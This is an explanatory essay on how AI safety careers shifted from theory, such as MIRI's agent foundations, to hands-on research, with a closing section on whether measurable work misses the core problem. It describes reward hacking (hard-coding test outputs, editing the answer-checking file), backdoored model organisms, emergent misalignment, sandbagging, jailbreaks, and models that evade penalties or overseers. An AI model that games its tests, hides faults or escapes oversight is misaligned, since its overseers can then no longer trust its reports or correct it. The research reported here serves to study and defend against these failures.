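# Careers in AI safety: the shift from theoretical research to hands-on work

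## What early AI safety work was like and why it gave little feedback

AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from AI systems, whether the cause is misuse, accidents or systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Theoretical alignment research is conceptual or mathematical and does not depend on experiments with existing models. A theorist might try to work out what probability an ideal reasoner should give to a mathematical statement it has not had time to prove. Empirical research tests ideas through experiments on existing models. An experimenter might train a language model to deceive its users and then see whether a proposed detector catches the lies.

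Until about 2020, a career in AI safety usually meant doing theoretical research or persuading other people that the problem was real. Employers have since added jobs in experimental research, engineering, security, model testing, policy and operations, and people in the field disagree about how much of the problem those jobs address and who can get them. A drawback of the earlier careers was the lack of feedback, meaning timely evidence of whether a piece of work had succeeded.

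### What an entrant could do in 2016

Holden Karnofsky saw the early field as a funder, having co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models. He discussed the early period in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He recalled that someone who wanted to help in about 2016 could do alignment research, raise awareness, or build up the community of people who cared. Alignment research meant theorising, writing research agendas for others to pursue, or running laborious experiments that might reveal a little.

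Early AI safety work suited self-motivated people who did not mind being unsure whether they were making progress. When Karnofsky praised his own staff, he felt he was only giving an opinion, because hardly anyone produced anything he could measure. Community builders did not really know who had joined, why they had joined, or whether they did any good. Karnofsky thinks this has since reversed.

In September 2021 Karnofsky finished a series of essays on the idea that this could be the most important century in history. He had trouble ending it with the usual call to action because, as he explained in *Call to Vigilance*, too many questions remained open about which actions would help and which would do harm. He now remembers the essay as having no actions to offer, which is slightly unfair. It advised readers to learn about AI and the relevant areas of policy, move their careers that way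 when a chance came, meet other people with the same concern, and fill in a form so that he could find them if a suitable job appeared. Nearly all of this was preparation, so a reader who followed all of it would have been better placed to help later but would still have had no project to work on.

### What agent foundations research was for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the purest example of the theoretical career. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its chief executive, Malo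 Bourgon. It began full-time technical research only in 2013, with a programme called agent foundations.

Agent foundations was an attempt to describe exactly how an AI system can reason when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. Such a system is much smaller than that world, may have to reason about itself or a more powerful successor, and may have parts with conflicting goals. The usual mathematical models leave out these conditions because they place the decision-maker outside the world, like a player above a chessboard, with one fixed channel for what it sees and another for what it does. One problem the field studied was logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it provides no way to assign odds to an unproved theorem. In 2016 MIRI produced logical induction, a method for assigning such odds.

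No developer could have used logical induction to make a product safer, and MIRI did not expect one to. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018), writing as MIRI's executive director, said the purpose was "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He borrowed Yudkowsky's analogy of people trying to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered Newtonian mechanics. They need the concepts to state their problem before they need a better rocket. MIRI staff were betting that early theory would make aligned systems easier to design later, a belief set out in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*.

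This is a reasonable bet, and basic science has often succeeded this way. But it takes a long time to learn whether the bet was right, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the work.

### No models that could show the problem

The AI systems of 2016 were too limited to misbehave in the ways that worried people. Soares gave the example of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat champions at chess and Go. Both programs reasoned only about the game board, so nobody had to fear that AlphaGo would try to seize power, however large the computer it ran on. Soares thought some alignment difficulties appear only once a system is reasoning about the real world, though he admitted that he could not say precisely what that phrase meant.

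This severely handicapped researchers. Suppose a researcher feared that a capable system would behave well only while people were watching. Testing a remedy required a system that could tell when people were watching, and none existed. Colleagues could judge whether an idea was elegant, but no experiment could show that it was wrong.

Theorists also had to guess what kind of AI would eventually matter. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked a group of technical advisers about agent foundations. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of an industrial revolution) arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. The most capable models since then have all come from deep learning. The theory may still prove useful, but a young mathematician choosing the field in 2016 could not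 check the guess and could have spent years on work that depended on a wrong one.

### No agreed test of success

Open Philanthropy's documents from 2016 support Karnofsky's memory that funders could not tell how the work was going. The staff called MIRI's research "especially difficult to evaluate" and set up an unusually thorough review. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, four of which had been written up as papers. Two of four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and then everyone on the funder's side met for a day.

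They judged the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one paper a clear exception. They thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce the total output in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

Before the review, MIRI predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. If MIRI was right, the review could not distinguish success from failure. A sceptic will object that the prediction gave MIRI an excuse for a poor review. Open Philanthropy recorded the prediction and conceded that it saw no compelling alternative to the methods it was using. It also noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about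 MIRI, possibly because he understood the problem better than the others.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* then announced $3.75 million over three years, raising the funder's support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety, a combination the funder had not managed to find before. It had also made more grants in the area by then, and worried less that a big one would look like an endorsement. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, and it said that it would not generally give a lab so much on the basis of such a review alone. The staff understandably gave weight to the best-qualified opinion they had, but such a large increase based mainly on one person's review suggests that nobody had a better way to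 judge the work.

MIRI tried to create its own feedback by forecasting its progress on each research topic and scoring the forecasts afterwards. MIRI's *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018) reports that for 2016 the staff had expected little progress on Vingean reflection, the problem of how a system could trust reasoning more powerful than its own, and significant progress on value learning and error tolerance. The opposite happened. MIRI counted this as several failures of prediction and warned that a new set of categories, which put most of those topics under one label, made the old forecasts look more accurate than they had been. MIRI was candid about these results, but its staff were judging their own progress.

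Secrecy further reduced the number of people who could judge the work. In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most results by default. It feared that insights about alignment might help others build more powerful AI, and it had noticed that its researchers thought more freely in private. Soares expected the policy to have substantial costs, including the loss of useful criticism from visitors and outside researchers. He also acknowledged that, for the time being, people would have to recognise progress "mostly via abstract arguments".

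### Few employers and few mentors

When researchers cannot rely on experiments to find their mistakes, the next best source of correction is an experienced supervisor. The advisers who compared MIRI's output to that of an unsupervised student added that a supervised one would have done substantially more in the same time. Most people entering the field had little prospect of finding such a supervisor. One reason Open Philanthropy gave for funding MIRI at all was that so few people or organisations worked on the problem full-time.

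MIRI was small. Its 2016 budget was about $2 million, and Soares told the funder that $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight people in support. Yet two years later *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, a survey for donors, still described it as the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI. MIRI also hired very selectively. Before it changed its programme, the only way it knew to speed up its research was to hire what Soares called a relatively atypical breed of mathematician. It wanted an extremely close match in research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them.

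That kind of taste is hard to acquire alone, and without results, a candidate who lacked it might never find out. Some people did get mentoring, often informally. As late as 2020, MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger listed among his highlights of the year that he had started mentoring two people who wanted to work on AI safety.

### MIRI's verdict on itself

The programme that MIRI began in 2017 was supposed to be easier to staff and quicker to learn from. MIRI described the new projects as relying much more on hands-on programming. The researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small automatic adjustments. They sought new foundations for optimisation that people could understand and align from the start, and planned to test their intuitions by building software in rapid cycles. In November 2018 Soares invited engineers from varied backgrounds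 to apply, and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

The project lasted about two more years. In December 2019 MIRI still thought it was making steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) included a statement from Soares that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether it had failed because of how they carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left, and others stayed to see what they could salvage.

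Practical work did not always bring feedback. MIRI had engineers writing code during those years to test theorists' intuitions about a kind of AI that nobody had built. When the effort stalled, they could not tell which part had failed. Writing code did not help much because they had no system whose behaviour could settle the question.

After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI changed its purpose in 2023. Bourgon wrote that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what the problem required. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, which made them think that dangerous systems might need few or no further advances. The public and politicians were also more willing to listen than MIRI had assumed. An article by Yudkowsky was *TIME* magazine's most visited page for a week, and Bourgon attended a United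 States Senate forum where the majority leader opened by asking attendees for their probability of doom. MIRI now ranks policy and communications above research, and its goal is an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In a dissent attached to Bourgon's statement, one colleague argued that MIRI still had most to offer in research and should hire more people for empirical work.

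MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed the new priority, and the agent foundations team left that summer to continue as independent researchers. By December, MIRI (2024) was telling supporters that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. MIRI had insisted in 2018 that its research was in no way outreach, but by 2024 it had gone back to persuading people.

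People still disagree about whether agent foundations failed. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee, speaking personally, called the team a slam dunk for its time and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The reviewers of 2016 would presumably not have agreed. Nearly a decade after their review, neither side had a result it could expect the other to accept.

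### Hands-on work before 2020

Not all early AI safety work was purely theoretical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, the same year as the MIRI review, dealt with everyday failures of machine learning and used a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter. It might also hide a mess from its own camera and collect the reward for a clean room. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without accomplishing the intended task. For each problem, the paper suggested experiments for existing systems. Its six authors included all four of the advisers who had judged MIRI's papers. These advisers were themselves pursuing a different approach, and their doubts about agent foundations were partly a disagreement over method.

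A year later Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind ran an experiment of this hands-on kind. They wanted to train a system to do something easy to recognise but hard to define in code, such as a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated one-legged robot and picked the better clip. One model learned to predict the person's choices, and the robot then trained to earn a high score from that model. It learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Anyone could see whether the method had worked by watching the robot try a backflip.

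By 2018 there were career guides to AI safety. 80,000 Hours published an AI safety syllabus in August 2016 and an interview with Jan Leike in March 2018 on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher. In November 2018 it published a guide to the field for machine learning engineers, written by Catherine Olsson of Google Brain, and an interview in which she and Daniel Ziegler compared doing a doctorate with going straight into programming. Ziegler had left a machine learning PhD at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for an OpenAI interview and got the job.

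MIRI also had more to do with machine learning than its reputation suggests. In May 2016 it announced a second research agenda, on systems descended from the machine learning of the time. *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* describes a later MIRI program, run by Shlegeris, that paid people to study machine learning for three months so that they could move into AI safety.

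Researchers could run safety experiments well before 2020, and a few jobs doing so existed, but the available AI systems limited what they could study. They could learn a good deal from watching a simulated robot exploit a badly chosen reward. But the robot could not understand a written instruction and decide to ignore it, or give a false account of what it had done. Most people had entered the field because of failures like these, and researchers did not yet have systems in which to study them.

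### How that changed

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could attempt a wide range of tasks from a description and a few examples in ordinary language. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI trained both to be helpful partly by having people compare written answers. This method was adapted from early safety research, in which people had compared video clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. It was now part of a mass-market product, and anyone with an internet connection could examine its faults.

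New employers appeared alongside the models. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and two nonprofits, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, began work the same year. Christiano led the Alignment Research Center, whose team for testing models became a separate organisation, METR, in 2023. MIRI helped to set up a shared office for Redwood and other groups, and Bourgon mentions that it often sent researchers and engineers there when they did not fit its own, much narrower needs. Governments followed in November 2023, when the United Kingdom launched an AI Safety Institute and the United States announced one. For the first time, a civil servant's job could be to test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

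## The view that the work is now concrete and open to many skills

In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky predicted that people with specific skills would find more and more ways to help. By January 2024, two months after the United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute, he thought this was coming true. In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2024) pointed readers to the new institute, METR, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and fellowships that lead to policy jobs in Washington.

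Karnofsky wanted jobs that would suit people who knew little about AI risk, at organisations settled enough to have clear goals. To find them, he looked mainly for employers with at least ten openings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Many of the openings were for software engineers, and he thought a strong engineer with no background in AI might fit several. He also expected some openings for generalists, who would benefit from experience in research or project management. He warned that the jobs were demanding.

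Many of these jobs served a single plan. Staff would write evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. If a test showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer would have to take precautions, at first under its own policy and eventually, Karnofsky hoped, under international rules. By July 2025, when he recorded his interview with 80,000 Hours, his list of useful work went far beyond this plan. He had also come to think that slightly too many people were going into policy, especially US federal policy, at a time when Washington was not very receptive. He still considered policy good work, but a reader who had moved to Washington on his advice could have been barely a year into a first job there.

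### Well-scoped object-level work

Karnofsky calls the new kind of project "well-scoped object-level work". "Object-level" work acts on the risk directly, rather than by changing what other people do, as campaigning and recruiting do. "Well-scoped" means that it has a clear goal and a recognisable result. In the interview, he said the worker also has a manager and belongs to an organisation that supports the effort.

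Karnofsky admits that the concept is not new, and in most occupations it would describe an ordinary job. AI safety used to have few such jobs. He recalls that even around 2020 funders most wanted people who could found an organisation, because the ideas were still too vague to hand to an employee. He now advises most people who want to work on AI safety to look through the existing organisations and apply for a job at one they like.

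Karnofsky also expects clearer results to make these better places to work. When staff can see whether a safeguard works, managers can base performance reviews on that, and merit is more likely to outweigh office politics. People who disliked the earlier field may have been put off by the uncertainty or the need to motivate themselves, and both matter less in a job like this. He worries that many of them have not looked at AI safety again and still picture it as it was.

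Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, put the strongest version of the claim at the top of his summary, writing that "whatever your skills are, there is probably a way to use them". Employers may not pay for every useful skill, though, and Karnofsky told listeners that he could not guarantee them a job. He can point to experiments with results to show that the work is concrete, but his case that it is open to nearly everyone is weaker because it relies mostly on the variety of the projects.

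### The projects on his list

Karnofsky went through the projects quickly in the interview without numbering them, and 80,000 Hours counted 39. They fall roughly into technical and non-technical work, though several need both.

| Type of work | Area | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Alignment experiments | Reducing reward hacking; building models with secret loyalties, or models that pass messages people cannot detect, and looking for countermeasures |
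| Technical | Evaluations | Finding out whether a model can pretend to be less capable than it is |
| Technical | Training for useful skills | Making models better at alignment research, forecasting, or finding and patching software flaws |
| Technical | Misuse safeguards | Blocking help with biological and chemical weapons |
| Technical | Security | Stopping people or AI systems from sabotaging AI research |
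| Non-technical | Rules for models | Deciding whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict |
| Non-technical | Dealings with AI systems | Deciding when researchers may lie to a model, and how to make a promise to one that it could believe |
| Non-technical | Relationships with AI | Tracking how many people say they are in love with an AI system, and designing policies to discourage it |
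| Non-technical | Pandemic preparedness | Distributing and stockpiling very effective masks |

Several of the technical projects depend on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a fault so they can study it and test remedies. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) made one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. They trained a model on 6,000 requests for code that contained an odd string of characters, each paired with insecure code, and on 6,000 examples of secure code without the string. The model then gave misaligned answers when the string appeared and behaved well otherwise.

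A planted fault is useful because the researcher knows the right answer. If someone searches an ordinary model for a backdoor and finds nothing, the model may be clean or the search may be poor. If the search misses a backdoor the team planted, it has failed. This kind of experiment changed Karnofsky's opinion of alignment research. At Open Philanthropy, he was willing to fund it but didn't expect much from it. He now wants to "shovel people into it".

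Misuse safeguards apply to models that people are already using. Engineers build systems that detect and block dangerous requests, then try to defeat those systems themselves. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its restrictions). Karnofsky partly credits Anthropic's safety policy, because the company had publicly promised a standard of protection and had to find the people and money to meet it. He recalls that the security team also got more staff after saying it could not comply with the policy without them. He thinks much of the same engineering would help catch an AI system sabotaging the company that built it.

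On the non-technical side, someone has to decide how a model should behave before engineers can train it to behave that way. The people writing the rules must settle whom the model obeys when a customer asks for something that the business running the service has forbidden. They must also settle when it should protect a user's long-term interests against the user's wishes, and whether it should ever try to stop a human plot. A lawyer or a philosopher could plausibly do this as well as a programmer could. But success is harder to recognise in this work, because measuring how often a model follows a rule doesn't show whether the rule is right.

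The same difficulty came up when Karnofsky called model welfare, the question of whether AI systems can be well or badly off, a "really tractable" area. Wiblin asked how anyone could know what sort of time a model was having. Karnofsky replied that people may never know more than they do now about whether AI systems are conscious. Developers can still find out which preferences a model expresses consistently, and can give it small things like a way to end a conversation. Anthropic already had one person working on this full-time and was hiring another. Developers can easily tell whether the feature for ending a conversation works, but if Karnofsky is right about consciousness, they won't find out whether it did the model any good. His description of work in which people know whether they solved the problem therefore fits the technical half of his list much better than it fits model welfare.

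### Karnofsky's interest in the argument

Karnofsky has a large personal stake in this view. He works at Anthropic, and his wife co-founded it and is its president. He has a financial interest in the company through her, and in 2024 he also disclosed one in OpenAI. He told Wiblin that he was not exactly a neutral party, and that nobody would see him as neutral if he went to a nonprofit instead. Anthropic benefits when capable people decide that AI safety offers good jobs, and it benefits more if they also accept his argument that an AI company is often a good place to do that work.

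He also sees less of the field than he did as a funder, when he had a view of nearly all of it. By 2025 he was viewing it from inside one company. He introduced the projects as "just stuff I happen to know about" and asked listeners not to treat them as a complete list or as the best options. The list is therefore good evidence that such projects exist, but poor evidence of how many people they employ or what share of the field they make up.

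His interest matters less where others have tried the work and published the results. Several teams have done this with the example he explained at greatest length, a way to reduce reward hacking.

### One example: reducing reward hacking

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a sorting function and checks it with one test. The model can pass by writing code that ignores its input and returns the list the test expects. Training reinforces whatever earned a high score, so the model learns to cheat.

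The obvious remedy is a better test, an approach described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi. In training, the models were supposed to repair faulty software, but some found the published repair and copied it. The developers removed the leaked solutions and restricted network access. They then used a separate "hack agent" to look for remaining ways to cheat, closing the gaps it found and rerunning it until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any of the environments. This task is very well scoped, though the stopping point depends on how good the hack agent is at finding exploits.

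Karnofsky described a stranger remedy, in which the developer keeps the bad test but changes the instructions. During training, the developer tells the model that reward hacking is fine and that only the score matters. Once the model is in use, the developer tells it the opposite. The hope is that a model with permission to cheat will learn only to follow instructions, instead of learning to cheat as it would without permission. In July 2025 Karnofsky said this "apparently somewhat works".

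Two teams published tests of the idea that October. They had been working separately, and when they discovered the overlap, Daniel Tan of one team suggested the name "inoculation prompting" to the other.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) began with simple Python problems and Qwen-2-7B, a small language model. Each problem came with one visible test, and the team trained the model only on answers that cheated by hard-coding the expected value. They then gave it new problems and checked its answers against the visible test and two hidden ones. They counted an answer as correct if it passed all three tests and as a reward hack if it passed only the visible one. The team used the rates of correct answers and reward hacks to judge whether a remedy had helped.

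To test the remedy, the team trained the model on the same cheating answers but added an instruction to each problem. One of the four wordings told the model to write code that would pass the given test and "fail on all other inputs". The team removed the instruction before testing. The inoculated models wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than the model trained without the instruction. All four wordings also worked better than training the model normally and asking it for a general solution at test time. With two of the wordings, the model was better at the problems than before training, even though all the training answers were cheats. When half of the training answers were honest, this was true of all four wordings.

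The team also checked whether any change of prompt between training and testing would work. Irrelevant instructions, such as one forbidding the programming language C#, were much less effective. The method also helped in three other settings, where the training data taught models to rely on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, agree with a user's wrong arithmetic, or write abusive replies.

The team suggested testing possible instructions on the model before training and using the one that most reliably produces the bad behaviour. In four cases, the correlation between this measure and the success of the inoculation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the fifth case, the original Qwen experiment, the test could not guide the choice because none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat.

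The paper is also a fair example of how such a project runs. Wichers ran the experiments in the four main settings, and Ebtekar worked on the theory. Three others had built a proof of concept, and four people advised throughout. Their affiliations include Anthropic, Redwood Research and two fellowships, fixed-term programmes in which newcomers do a project under an experienced mentor. The project has all four of Karnofsky's features, if an adviser counts as a manager.

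The work was less tidy than his account suggests. In the arithmetic setting, an instruction to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers. When the team changed "behave" to "respond", much of the benefit disappeared. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be brittle. Preliminary experiments suggested that it may weaken with longer training, and two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave when asked to. Tan and colleagues called some of their own results mysterious. It was much easier for the researchers to see whether a prompt had worked than to explain why.

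Tan's team also measured something different, so the two results can't simply be added together. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start to praise Nazis. The team added a sentence to the training data telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This almost eliminated the general misbehaviour across three sets of training data, one of which consisted of reward hacks. But the models kept the narrow habit they had learned from each set, whereas Wichers's team had reduced the cheating itself.

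Both teams trained their models to imitate written examples. Karnofsky was talking about reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things for itself and training strengthens whatever scores well. *Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closer to that. It gave two small Qwen models arithmetic puzzles in which a model could cheat by altering the file that checked its answer. Both models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training with an inoculation prompt, but hardly ever when tested without it. Inoculation prompts can also be much more explicit. The prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) lists ways to cheat and, in one version, asks the model to use them because this will help developers find weak spots.

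Karnofsky's claim that inoculation prompting "somewhat works" has held up reasonably well in small experiments, including some by people with no connection to Anthropic. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also used the technique in training its production models.

### Whether the fault has gone or is only hidden

Karnofsky added a caveat to this example. A lower rate of reward hacking might mean that the model cheats less, or that training has made it better at avoiding detection. He thought researchers could put some limits on the second possibility, because the models of mid-2025 were unreliable and not very capable. A model that often fails at ordinary tasks will probably also fail to hide its cheating. He did not say how tight those limits were.

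Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem, though without deliberate deception by the model. They tested three remedies for emergent misalignment, including inoculation prompting. The treated models looked fine on the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck, but the bad behaviour came back when the researchers altered the questions to resemble the training data.

Their clearest figures come from a different remedy, diluting the bad training data with good data. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of the time when they told it to put its answers in a code template. A team that tested only the ordinary questions would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

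With inoculation prompting, the inoculation prompt itself, or something that looked like it, triggered the misbehaviour. Even a harmless instruction with the opposite meaning could do so if it had a similar form. The effect was weaker but did not disappear when the models trained on answers they had generated themselves, or on examples that included reasoning, both of which are closer to how companies train their products. Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies may be worth using, since they often remove the misbehaviour from ordinary use and make it less common even when a trigger is present. They object to treating a clean result on the standard tests as proof that the misbehaviour is gone.

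This also changes how to interpret *Countdown-Code*, which took the sharp fall in cheating as a sign that the models had tied the behaviour to the prompt and had not deeply absorbed it. That is good news as long as nothing resembling the prompt appears in use, but developers cannot count on this because they do not control what people type.

Within a year of the first papers, researchers had proposed a remedy and found a flaw in it, and others had begun work on a fix. By June 2026, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) was testing a further stage of training for inoculated models. The researchers put the inoculation prompt back and trained each model to answer as it would have without it. They compared this method with four other training methods on three models and three sets of harmful data.

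The checks so far support a modest version of Karnofsky's claim. Researchers could find what the standard tests missed, but they knew where to look because they had chosen the training data themselves and could write questions that resembled it. This helped them more than the weakness of the models did. A company that trains a model on enormous and varied data has no short list of triggers to try, and sceptics doubt that results from weak models will carry over to much stronger ones.

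## The view that measurable work can miss the main problem

Some AI safety researchers think their field now gets clear results because it has moved to easier questions. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compared most of his colleagues to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see. He thought they were choosing problems they could solve over problems that might decide whether humanity survives. He had hoped that alignment researchers would settle on shared methods and then make much faster progress, but by December 2024 he had nearly given up that hope.

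### How careers reward visible results

Wentworth's main explanation is about who stays in the field. He imagines two new graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report information it has but does not reveal in its answers. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a physicist's account of a two-week visit, gives the example of a system that helps prevent bank robberies by predicting what a camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the system may predict a normal picture even though it has, in some sense, detected that a robbery is under way. After a few months, Alice correctly decides that she is making no progress and leaves for a job in AI governance.

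Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He soon gets some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. It is easy to see that Bob has produced something but very hard to measure whether he has made humanity any safer, and over time the field fills up with people like him.

Wentworth thinks people also steer themselves away from hard problems. A newcomer who reaches the core of one may see nowhere to start and turn back to an easier version within seconds. She then finds a justification, for instance that her work will help with near-term AI systems and that those systems will solve the rest. He suspects something similar happens at companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI and consults two safety experts will probably adopt whichever expert's views are easier to reconcile with racing.

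Visible results mostly come from present models, because nobody can experiment on future ones. In *PSA*, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) pointed out that few people in AI safety work directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They took no position on whether this was a mistake. One commenter said it might be, because the easiest methods to find today depend on the model being weak, so people who aim to align current systems will gravitate towards methods that later stop working. Karnofsky's reassurance that the models of mid-2025 were too unreliable to hide their cheating well has the same flaw, because it becomes weaker as models improve.

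The last step in the argument is that the decisive failures may appear only in systems more capable than their overseers. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he resumed leading the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that summer, Christiano explained how this could happen. He wrote that developers can penalise bad behaviour during training, but a model may respond by getting better at avoiding the penalty instead of dropping the behaviour. People can retrain such a model as long as they can still catch it. A sufficiently powerful model could stop them from noticing, or from taking back control, and they would not get another try. Tests would not help with a model whose real goal was to reach as many users as possible, since it would do whatever made it look aligned.

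MIRI accepts this argument and has largely given up on solving the problem in time. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon said the institute had become more pessimistic about technical alignment research succeeding unless policy gave researchers more time. MIRI still supported a small amount of such research in late 2025, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. It warned of extinction again in a 2026 statement by Aaron Scher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf.

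Wentworth's account of careers is plausible, but it cannot show that the field has gone wrong. He admits that people like Bob would multiply in the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. He assumes they are not, and refers doubtful readers to other essays, including one by Soares. In a later review of the essay, one critic replied that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible prioritisation of problems that people can make progress on. The critic also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of the people in MATS, a fellowship for new researchers. Another reviewer found the essay insightful on a second reading, but thought that people with well-developed research taste could do great alignment work by following their curiosity.

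### Whether findings carry over to stronger models

The disagreement is about whether findings from present models will hold for much more capable ones. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, say that developers can observe alignment in situations they control, such as training and testing, but need it to extend to situations they cannot easily control, such as long tasks out in the world. They consider most of the AI companies' methods "essentially reactive", meaning that the methods work for now but give no way to know whether or when they will fail. Similarly, the alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) wrote in its research agenda that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of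 what people can.

Christiano doubts that the field's variety gives it something to fall back on, because many of the methods could fail together. Adjusting training to produce better behaviour would stop working if very capable models learned to game their training however developers arranged it. Monitoring would fail once people could not recognise a malicious act even when someone pointed it out. Better detection would reveal the problem but not fix it. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He does not consider the other 70–80% safe, since developers could still apply workable methods badly.

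The best recent evidence that remedies can work beyond the cases they were developed on is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The researchers had AI agents look for ways to retrain a misbehaving model. The agents worked on ten common failures one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. The researchers then tested the best methods on a held-out benchmark and in long, open-ended conversations run by an auditing tool called Petri. The methods significantly reduced the targeted failures, and the improvement extended to both tests and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

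This is a stronger result than a good score on the original test, because the methods had to work on material that had not guided the search. But the researchers already knew which failures to look for and how to measure them. A model 4.7 times the size of another may also still be easy for people to catch lying.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that looked safe on ordinary questions misbehaved again when asked to answer in a code template. If such a small change can bring a fault back in the same model, a good score on one set of tests is weak evidence of how a new model will behave when doing different work.

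So some remedies still work on harder tests and larger models, while others fail when the format changes, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will keep working. Neither experiment involved a model that could outwit the people checking it. Researchers can only study that case through imitations that sceptics do not trust, such as faults planted in weaker models.

### The case for continuing with experiments

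MIRI's history shows that theory did not have a reliable test of success either. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from before 2025, was sceptical of Christiano's mathematical approach because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition. The essay predicted that progress in alignment would come the same way. A commenter on *PSA* thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because developers had built very capable AI without first understanding intelligence.

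Others in that discussion objected that theory sometimes comes first. Einstein published the equations of general relativity in 1915, and physicists did not detect the gravitational waves he predicted until 2015. The commenters also argued about nuclear reactors and stealth aircraft without reaching agreement. These analogies do not help much, because engineers can build another aircraft if the first one shows up on radar. One participant conceded that theory without experiments has a poor record, but thought that experimenting on a superintelligence would kill everyone, and so preferred theory even though it probably would not work.

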